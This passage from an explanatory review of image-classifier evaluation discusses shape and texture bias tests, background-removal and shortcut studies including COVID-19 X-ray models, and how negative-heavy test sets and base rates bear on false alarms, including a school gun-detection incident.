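The fine shuffle did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts, rather than on texture. The network's design alone does not determine this reliance, because a ResNet-50 trained for longer on more heavily altered pictures lost much less accuracy. However, some modern training methods cut out or mask parts of pictures, and the team acknowledges that this resembles the shuffle and may have prepared the networks for it.

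Comparing the columns is risky because the treatments differ in strength. When Burgert and colleagues measured the effects on 800 photographs, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A stronger filter might have hurt the networks' performance more. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks were tested on the same alterations. These comparisons show that the basic ResNet-50 was more sensitive than people to every treatment, including the loss of texture.

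The fine shuffle also destroys most of the evidence that a BagNet would use. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about one in 50 of the possible 33-pixel patches lies entirely inside a tile. The rest cross a seam and show a combination of pieces that was not in the photograph. A network that recognises small patches should therefore lose much of its accuracy after this shuffle, so a large loss does not show that a network uses the shape of the whole object.

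### Photographs, medical images and aerial pictures

Style transfer needs classes with recognisable shapes and textures, which most medical images do not have. Suppression works on any kind of picture, so Burgert and colleagues could apply it to ResNet-50 networks trained on 15 collections from three fields. The collections have different numbers of classes, so the team rescaled the results:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

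For example, if a network with ten classes falls from 90% to 50%, where guessing gives 10%, its relative accuracy is 40/80, or 50%.

For everyday photographs, shuffling lowered accuracy the most. For medical images, removing colour caused large losses in most collections, including stained tissue and blood cells, but not in chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing moderately lowered accuracy on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on pictures of skin lesions or retinas. For aerial and satellite pictures, smoothing and removing colour each substantially lowered accuracy in all five collections. Many classes in these pictures, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns without a characteristic outline, so a network that relies on texture to recognise them may be using the right cue.

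Even among photographs, the effect depends on the class. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the six-by-six shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes. The classes least affected by the shuffle included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, which all have a distinctive surface. Smoothing still reduced accuracy by 38% on average, so these results do not show that texture is unimportant to a network trained on ImageNet.

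### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues also compared shape with texture, but with new images and a new score. Their test, REFINED-BIAS, has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, which the team processed to isolate the relevant cue and then checked by eye. Each image presents one cue, and the network may output any class.

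The score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers, so it is 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. If the correct class comes first, second and tenth on three images, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. A network's average for shape is called its shape sensitivity, and its average for texture is its texture sensitivity. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of both gives a preference comparable to the old shape bias. The separate sensitivities also show when a network recognises neither cue, which the ratio alone would not reveal.

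The new test changes several comparisons between networks. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49, almost no preference, on the new ones. Adversarial training made networks look more shape-biased on the cue-conflict images than methods meant to promote shape. On the new images, it produced no significant preference and did not increase sensitivity to either cue. Swin, a transformer that combines information from gradually larger areas, was more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT on the new images, though it showed less shape preference than the ViT on the cue-conflict images.

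ResNets whose weights are stored at lower and lower precision, down to 2 bits, show more clearly how the old score can mislead. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. The new test showed them becoming less sensitive to both shape and texture, which is more plausible for networks that are gradually losing the ability to recognise anything.

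The two tests also give different results on which cue the more accurate networks prefer. On the cue-conflict images, the more accurate networks tended to prefer texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but shape among networks of different designs. On the new images, the more accurate networks preferred shape in both groups, and those in the ResNet-50 group were also more sensitive to both cues.

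Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference from methods designed to promote shape. This is weak evidence that the test measures the right thing. The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a preference of 0.49 depends on how recognisable the chosen clocks are compared with the chosen strawberries. The separate shape and texture sensitivities are more informative than the new ratio.

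### The same pieces in two arrangements

A network can recognise a clean outline and still be unable to use the arrangement of parts in a more complicated picture. Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks can use arrangement with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same colours and textures, so a network cannot use these to tell which animal is present.

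The team made the pairs with an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. The generator first estimates how to make the current picture look more like a wolf. The program then shuffles the pieces into the second arrangement, and the generator estimates how to make that picture look more like an elephant. The program moves the second estimate back into the first arrangement and combines the two estimates. After many steps, the pieces look like a wolf in the first arrangement and an elephant in the second.

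The test has 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it identifies both pictures correctly. Guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network can't improve its score just by becoming less sensitive to texture, since it still has to name both animals.

ResNet-50 identified 16.7% of the pairs. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so local features, including those at the seams between pieces, helped little. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, a similar transformer trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

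Stylised training and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. They apparently make networks less responsive to texture without making them much better at recognising how parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer, solves the task. Transformers combine information from different patches of a picture through a step called attention. When the team restricted attention in a middle layer to patches at most one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply. When they blocked these nearby patches and allowed only distant ones, the score hardly changed. This is direct evidence that DINOv2 recognises the animals by combining distant parts of the picture.

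SigLIP and DINOv2 may also have done better partly because their training data included more images in the anagrams' style. The anagrams are all generated paintings in black on grey, which look unlike ImageNet photographs. These two networks learned from much larger and more varied collections, which probably contained more paintings.

### Training with poor vision first

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that gradually became clearer, much as a child's vision does. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 into a schedule for changing the pictures' sharpness, colour and contrast. Pictures start out blurred and grey, and gradually become sharper and more colourful. For contrast, a program splits each picture into waves of different widths and deletes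 those that are too weak for a person of the simulated age to see. The threshold starts at roughly 1/20,000 to 1/2,500 of the power of the strongest wave, depending on the setting, and falls with age.

The team trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One setting of the new method raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and a setting chosen to favour shape bias reached 90%. The team tested all these networks on ordinary sharp pictures.

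Of the three changes, contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. The contrast schedule alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. Shape bias was lower when the researchers used the same range of alterations in random order, so the benefit does not come only from more varied training pictures.

The method removes fine, faint detail from many training pictures, so the higher shape bias might only mean that the networks had learned less about texture. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested networks on IllusionBench, a set of scenes whose contents are arranged to form one of 16 hidden shapes. A standard ResNet-50 recognised the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised pictures did so in 14.3%. A network trained with the new method, using the setting that favoured shape, recognised it in 36.2%. This is better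 evidence than the shape-bias score that the training improved the use of shape, although the network still missed nearly two-thirds of the hidden shapes.

### Which claims hold across the tests

The tests all show that standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend more on local detail than people do. ResNet-50 favoured texture in cue-conflict images, lost most of its accuracy when photographs were shuffled in small tiles, and identified few of the anagram pairs. People did better whenever researchers gave them the same task. The faults in the cue-conflict images do not affect the results from shuffled photographs or anagrams, so the conclusion does not depend on style transfer.

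Whether the local detail counts as texture depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues call any region a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so the outline of a single bottle is local shape. A network that identifies bottles by a small piece of their outline could therefore count as texture-biased in one experiment and as relying on local shape in the other.

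The margin by which networks prefer texture to shape changes when testers remove the texture from the background, allow more classes as answers or show each cue separately. The preference is also not an unavoidable result of using a convolutional network, since Geirhos and colleagues' stylised training, modern training methods and the developmental schedule all changed the behaviour of the same ResNet-50 design. Burgert and colleagues present this as a correction, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data in 2018.

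A higher shape bias is also poor evidence that a network has become better at recognising shapes. Training on stylised images raised shape bias from 22% to 81% but barely helped with anagrams. Lowering the precision of a network's weights also raised its shape bias, even though the network got worse at recognising both shape and texture.

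## Does a classifier still name the object after the object has been removed?

A removal test takes the object out of the picture, whereas shape and texture probes change how the object looks. If a network still labels the picture "insect" after the insect has been removed, something else in the picture was enough to produce that label. The network may still use the insect when it is present. People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it.

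Testers can show the altered pictures to a network trained on ordinary photographs to find out what that network responds to. They can also train a new network on the altered pictures to find out how much information about the class remains in them, even if ordinary networks don't use it.

### Backgrounds alone

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle. They hid each object by covering the rectangle around it with copies of the surrounding background. They also cut objects out and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

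| Test picture | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The nine-class network named the missing object's class about four times as often as guessing would. Networks trained on all of ImageNet did much worse, and one scored 11.9%. Xiao and colleagues examined whether their finer classes or larger training set could explain the difference, but found no evidence for either.

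Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy even if the background suits the class, partly because the cut-out edges look unnatural. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure how much a network depends on the background by comparing the last two rows, which both use images with pasted objects. The difference is 14.3 percentage points for the nine-class network and 6.0 for the ImageNet network.

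Some backgrounds have a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network assign the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect picture made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds.

They also estimate that networks trained on a smaller set of pictures need the background to classify about 35% of test pictures correctly. The estimate includes every picture that a network classified correctly with its original background but not with a random one. In some of these cases, the new background may have misled a network that didn't need the original one, so the true share may be lower.

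Training a network on objects with random backgrounds made it rely less on the background. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was about 15%, and its accuracy on objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the original photographs. But it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

### When the mask itself affects the answer

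A picture with a covered object is also out of distribution, so the network may be responding to the cover. A black cut-out in the shape of a fish still shows the fish's outline. A black rectangle hides the outline, but it may also hide much of the background, and its proportions still give a hint about the object.

After removing an object, testers can fill the gap in different ways to check whether the fill affects the classifier's answers. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, list black, grey, random noise and coloured textures among the fills that earlier studies used. If the answers stay the same with different fills, they probably don't depend on the fill.

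In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, none newer than 2023, on objects cut out of photographs and placed on black, white and noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, but varied little between the three backgrounds.

To test backgrounds without objects, Bersch and colleagues used a program that paints over an object so that the scene appears to continue behind it. This avoids an obvious mask, but the program may add something new. When Liao and Chen asked an image generator for new backgrounds, it sometimes added fish to the sea or an insect to a flower. Bersch and colleagues had a person choose the area to repaint, repeat the process if necessary and inspect every result. They kept 1,137 scenes, though a faint trace of the object could have survived in some of them.

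Six representative networks named the missing object's exact class for 13.3% of these scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. For some of the 35 networks, the missing class was among the five most probable answers in about 40% of the scenes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing one, compared with about 3% by chance.

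Other wrong answers described the scene itself, such as "seashore" for a coast. Xiao and colleagues' networks had only nine classes, all animals or objects, so they couldn't give such answers. This may be one reason they named the missing object more often.

Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects into scenes from other classes. For every network, average accuracy fell by a total of 9 to 19 percentage points as the scene's original class became less similar to the object's class. The average covers 260 scenes, and in 76 of them accuracy tended to rise instead, most often in human surroundings such as roads and rooms. The researchers suggest that more kinds of object are plausible in such places, but did not test this.

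### A few scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed almost everything, background included. They looked for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep a network confident in its original answer when every other pixel has the average value of the image collection. Their method, backward selection, works as follows:

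1. Start with the whole picture and the class that the network assigns to it.
2. Mask one pixel, record the network's confidence in that class, and restore the pixel. Do this for every pixel that remains.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal reduced confidence the least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is masked.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until confidence reaches a chosen threshold, such as 99%.

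A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the full procedure runs the network 524,800 times. An ImageNet picture would need more than a billion runs. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore use the gradient to estimate the separate effect of masking each pixel, for all pixels at once, and mask many pixels in each round.

On CIFAR-10, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to be 99% confident. Carter and colleagues also took 100 complete pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence, kept only the 5% of pixels that the method removed last, and asked four people to classify the results. People classified 19.2% of the reduced pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% on complete CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers think colour helped people do better than chance, since blue pixels suggest an airplane,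 a ship or a bird.

The table shows several controls for one type of network, ResNet18. "Selected" pixels are those that backward selection removed last.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

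The network trained on complete pictures did no better than guessing when shown only random pixels, so a mostly blank picture alone does not lead to the right answer. But random pixels contain information about the class, because networks trained on them reached 51.3% accuracy. The ordinary network could not use this information, probably because such pictures were unfamiliar. A drop in accuracy after masking can therefore come from the mask as well as from the loss of the object.

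The selected pixels are harder to interpret. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data, classified only 25.8% of the first network's selected subsets correctly. The subsets resemble fooling images in this respect. The search leaves the colours of the remaining pixels unchanged, but it chooses the combination that the first network responds to most strongly. The results show that the network can be confident without a recognisable object, but not that it relied on those few pixels when classifying the whole image.

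Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the image collection, because new networks trained on them were almost as accurate as networks trained on complete pictures. But the original network's predictions guided the selection in both the training and the test pictures, so the positions of the pixels may reveal its answer. If the search tended to keep pixels near the top for airplanes and near the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn the class from the positions alone. The positions of random pixels can't reveal the original network's answer, so the 51.3% accuracy with random pixels is better evidence of what 5% of a picture contains.

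On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9.1% of the picture to be 90% confident. The selected pixels were often outside the object, such as the plate and table for a pizza, bamboo for a giant panda, and sky for a traffic light. They were also concentrated near the edges, which Carter and colleagues take as evidence that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, the fast method also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where it chose different pixels from the slower one, so part of this concentration may come from the method.

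Training can make networks need more of the picture. When the researchers blanked out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the sufficient subsets became larger. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary test pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on artificially corrupted ones.

### Real photographs of the companion

Researchers can also test a classifier without masks by using photographs that never contained the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for such photographs to test spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data but are not part of it. Their main example is the feeder that often appears beside hummingbirds.

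They first had to find out which companions a network had learned. A class score is a weighted sum of internal features, and the team recorded every term of this sum for all the training pictures of one class. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most from picture to picture. This splits the score of class $k$ into separate contributions:

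$$f_k(x) = \alpha_1(x) + \alpha_2(x) + \dots + \alpha_D(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha$ is the contribution of one component. For hummingbirds, one component had a high $\alpha$ in pictures with a feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the class's training pictures.

To see what a component responds to, the team started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to make that component's contribution as large as possible. They used an adversarially trained network because this process produces only meaningless noise with an ordinary one. If the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labelled it a hummingbird, the feeder alone might be enough for the label.

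For each class, a researcher looked at the ten components whose generated images received the highest confidence, along with the five training pictures that most activated each component and heat maps of the relevant areas. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The team then searched nine million photographs for ones that contained a feature associated with an object but not the object itself. The resulting test, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each photograph. Networks labelled feeders and red flowers as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas.

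The ordinary ImageNet list has no class for feeders, so "hummingbird" might be the closest available label. But networks also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, which the missing class does not explain because the list includes "bee".

Spurious ImageNet can't show how often classifiers name an absent object in ordinary use, because the team kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already given it the wrong class. The team uses AUROC to measure how well the probability a network assigns to a class separates genuine test pictures of the object from photographs showing only something that often appears with it. They don't report an overall rate of wrong labels.

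The network that guided the search had an average AUROC of only 63.0%, but it was also used to help choose the photographs. ViT-B, a transformer not used in the selection, scored 85.0%, meaning that in about 15% of comparisons it gave the class a higher probability for the companion photograph than for a genuine picture. The same design scored 91.7% when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with separate classes for some of the companions, including bird feeders. Networks trained on even larger web collections did not score higher than the best of those trained on ImageNet-21k.

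Knowing which component represents the feeder also allows a simple repair. Whenever the component's contribution to the hummingbird score is positive, Neuhaus and colleagues subtract it. Doing this for all the spurious features they had found raised the AUROC of the network used in the search from 63.0% to 76.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For most other networks, AUROC improved by less than two percentage points.

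### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They usually took the X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and the rest from different collections, so a network could succeed by recognising where an X-ray came from.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, trained AlexNet to identify which collection a chest X-ray came from when the centre of the image was covered. They used three large collections of chest X-rays and the main public collection of COVID-19 scans, which then contained 144 images. They shrank each scan until its shorter side was 360 pixels and placed a black square up to 300 pixels wide over the centre. On a square scan, the largest black square hides about 69% of the area, including most of the lungs.

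With the largest mask, AlexNet separated the COVID-19 collection from each of the others with an AUROC between 92.8% and 99.3%. By comparison, Maguolo and Nanni mention an AUROC of 76% for a network that distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs in complete scans. Every training image had the same mask, so the mask was not new to AlexNet and could not indicate which collection an image came from.

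Scans from one collection had strong contrast, and a scan's proportions could reveal its source, so the researchers also evened out the contrast, cropped the scans to similar proportions and used a smaller square. The AUROC was still between 92.1% and 97.4%, although AlexNet now assigned only 59 of the 144 COVID-19 scans to the right collection. As far as the records allowed, the researchers also avoided splitting one doctor's uploads between training and testing, so that AlexNet could not just recognise a particular hospital or machine.

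In a second experiment, the researchers trained AlexNet to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, again with the lungs covered, then tested it on the unseen third. AUROC fell to between 36% and 68%, and AlexNet labelled nearly all the scans as COVID-19. It had apparently learned the appearance of the two other training collections and treated anything else as COVID-19.

These experiments show that a network could learn to recognise the source, but not that networks trained on complete scans had done so. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by training networks on complete scans, following the methods of published studies. The networks did well on new scans from the same collections but lost about half of their performance on scans from other hospitals. Simpler networks lost as much, and a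 gap remained when only patients whose scans showed visible signs of the disease were counted.

Heat maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the edges of the scan and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between one scan with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one.

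Any cut-and-paste change might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of them raised the uninfected patient's odds as much as the letters had, and none lowered the infected patient's odds as much. Moving the shoulders of an uninfected patient to the top corners of the scan, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual scans, so they show that the cues can affect the network's answer but not how often they decide it.

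The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make uninfected scans look like COVID-19 scans. It changed the letters and borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, which is a sign of the disease. The researchers conclude that such signs account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They could not measure this share directly, so they inferred it from the drop in performance at other hospitals and from the shortcuts they found.

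*COVID-Net* (2020) reports a more favourable result for its own network. In an analysis of several example scans, the network based its decisions mainly on areas in the lungs. But Maguolo and Nanni mention that the healthy scans in its training data came from children. Lungs can reveal a patient's age, so a network can base its decisions on the lungs and still use age as a shortcut.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), a review of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans, examined 61 studies in detail. It found none of the models suitable for potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both.

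Testing at another hospital would have revealed that many of these networks relied on shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss shortcuts present at both hospitals. They found similar differences in how infected and uninfected patients were positioned in both of their datasets. A network that relied on positioning could therefore pass the outside test without detecting the disease.

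Better data collection can remove some shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, to check whether that property separates scans of patients with COVID-19 from scans of patients without it. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result covers only the properties tested. DeGrave and colleagues had combined scans of infected patients from one of those three collections, BIMCV, with scans of uninfected patients from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on this data still did poorly on scans from elsewhere.

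## What does a test set made mostly of negatives reveal?

For many vision systems, nearly every image is a negative, meaning that it contains none of the things the system should find. A security camera may record millions of frames for every one that shows a gun. Whether such a system's alarms can be trusted depends largely on how it handles negatives.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a gun detector raises an alarm for 95% of the images with a gun, which is its sensitivity, and for 1% of those without, which is its false-positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

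$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of images that show a gun.

On a balanced test of 10,000 images, half of them with guns, the detector raises 4,750 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only one image in 10,000 shows a gun, a million images contain 100 guns. The detector finds 95 of them and also raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 0.9%.

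A balanced test also hides most of the benefit of reducing false alarms. If the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, precision on the balanced test rises by just one percentage point. When one image in 10,000 contains a gun, precision rises from 0.9% to 49%. Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.01% requires many negatives.

### How many negatives a test needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is $p$, the probability that it raises no false alarm on $n$ independent negatives is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that could plausibly produce a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

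$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which is called the rule of three. A detector that passes 3,000 negatives without a false alarm could still have a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, because one in 20 detectors with that rate would pass by luck. In the example with a million images, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms for 95 correct ones. To support a claim that its rate is at most 0.01%, a detector would have to pass 30,000 negatives without a false alarm. A single false alarm among 3,000 negatives raises the upper limit on the rate from about 0.1% to about 0.16%.

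The rule assumes that the tester draws the negatives at random from the images the system will receive in use. Hand-picked probe images are not such a sample. The rule also assumes that the negatives are independent, which consecutive video frames are not, so 3,000 frames of one empty corridor count as far fewer than 3,000 independent images.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Omnilert is a program that searches security footage for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland signed a contract in 2023 to use it on about 7,000 cameras, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School, and armed police handcuffed and searched him.

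The company and the school system defended the program in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun and the system had "operated as designed". The superintendent said the program was supposed to raise an alert so that people could check it.

People did check the alert, according to four students who sued in November 2026. *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (IBTimes UK, 2026) summarises their complaint, which no court had yet ruled on. The students allege that Omnilert's staff approved the alert, which had a confidence rating of 90%, and that three school and police officials recognised the crisps and cancelled it within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, they allege, the principal sent a screenshot to a police officer based at the school, and patrol cars followed. Omnilert apologised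 to the students in a statement to WMAR-2 News, reported in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, and said it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

Even the cause of the alert is uncertain. According to EssentiallySports' *Fact Check* (2026), Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the program had reacted to a hand gesture.

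The inspector general also found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. A program could rate images 90% likely to show a gun and still be wrong that often. Suppose its ratings are accurate when half of the images show guns, so that among images rated 90%, nine show a gun for every one that doesn't. If only one image in 10,000 shows a gun, the ratio becomes nine for every 9,999, and an image rated 90% has about a 0.09% chance of showing a gun.

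The 99% figure describes precision and gives little information about the false-positive rate. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If each camera supplied one frame per second around the clock, the program would process about 605 million frames a day, and 12 false alerts would be a rate of two in 100 million. The program's own rate is probably higher, since Omnilert's staff review alerts before passing them on. But almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even when it classifies almost every frame correctly. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of two in 100 million would take about 150 million independent negatives.

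Negatives also can't show how many guns a system misses. The separate school system of Baltimore City uses Evolv, a weapons scanner at school entrances. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system* reports 14,000 entries a day at 27 schools. About 30% of entries trigger an alert, or some 4,200 a day. The scanners found no weapon in the previous school year, but the figures can't show whether there were any to find.

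### Letting a network choose the negatives

For a classifier, the negatives are pictures that show none of its classes. Random negatives are realistic, but most are easy. To find weaknesses with fewer images, testers look for hard negatives, which resemble the targets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe how a network was used to find the negatives in ImageNet-O, a well-known test set. Its makers started with ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed those classes. From the remaining pictures, they kept 2,000 that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes classified with high confidence.

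Keeping only the pictures that fool one network ties the test set to that network. Suppose two equally good networks each give confident answers to 2,000 out of 100,000 pictures that belong to none of their classes, and only 600 of these are the same. If a tester keeps the 2,000 that fooled the first network, the first network fails on 100% of the test and the second on 30%, although the true rate for both is 2%. Spurious ImageNet, whose makers also used networks to select photographs, has the same limitation.

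*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that ImageNet-O images "consistently cause models" to make confident mistakes. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports false-positive rates on ImageNet-O ranging from 18.0% to 69.2%.

### Negatives that contained a target

ImageNet-O has the same problem as Places, though to a lesser degree. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet object in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O pictures they inspected. Some labels overlap in meaning. ImageNet-O includes pickles, for example, although ImageNet has a class for cucumbers, and Places includes hayfields although ImageNet has a class for hay. In other pictures, an ImageNet object appears in the background. The share was much smaller in OpenImage-O (4.9%), where people had sorted the pictures, and in a collection of plants from the website iNaturalist (2.5%).

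Such pictures penalise better networks, as the zebras in the texture collection did, and they can also hide differences between detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a picture's internal features $h$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d^2 = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature normally varies within a class and how the features vary together. With a single feature, $d$ is the number of standard deviations between a picture's value and the class average. If a class averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a picture with a value of 9 is two standard deviations away, so $d^2$ is 4. The detector rejects pictures with a large $d^2$. When the team removed contaminated pictures from a sample of the Species collection, the false-positive rate fell by 33.2 percentage points for this detector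 and by 25.6 points for plain confidence.

*ClusterMine* (2025) shows that contamination can reverse a ranking. Of six detectors based on models like CLIP, MCM had the best AUROC on Places and the worst on NINCOv2, a hand-picked collection with almost no listed objects.

### Sixty-four classes checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made their own set of hand-checked photographs, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). The Species collection supplied 35 of its 64 classes, and the rest include food, household objects and scenes. The team consulted dictionary definitions and biological classifications for each class, and excluded any that matched even one of the keywords for an ImageNet class. They therefore rejected Sumatran orangutans, although the scientific name in ImageNet's entry refers only to the Bornean species.

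They then removed every picture with a visible or possible ImageNet object. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, the screen showed a vision transformer's top five predictions for each picture. This may have made them more likely to notice objects that the transformer recognised than objects it missed.

The team doesn't claim that the 64 classes are a random sample, because no one can sample from everything a classifier might encounter. They recommend reporting each class separately, and results vary widely between classes. The best combination they tested, a Mahalanobis detector on a pretrained vision transformer, had an average false-positive rate of 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for plain confidence on the same network. It rejected every California pitcher plant but accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 84% of the donuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas. Most classes have about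 100 pictures, so by the rule of three, even if a detector rejects every picture in a class, its true false-positive rate for that class could still be as high as about 3%.

The fur seals can be recognised. A similar transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified them correctly in 92% of the pictures.

A detector that works well on one network can work badly on another. On an EfficientNet trained with a much larger private collection, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 87.4% of NINCO, while plain confidence accepted 63.2%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K generally helped the detectors that use internal features, but some other kinds of pretraining didn't, even when they made the classifier more accurate.

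### Seventeen unit tests

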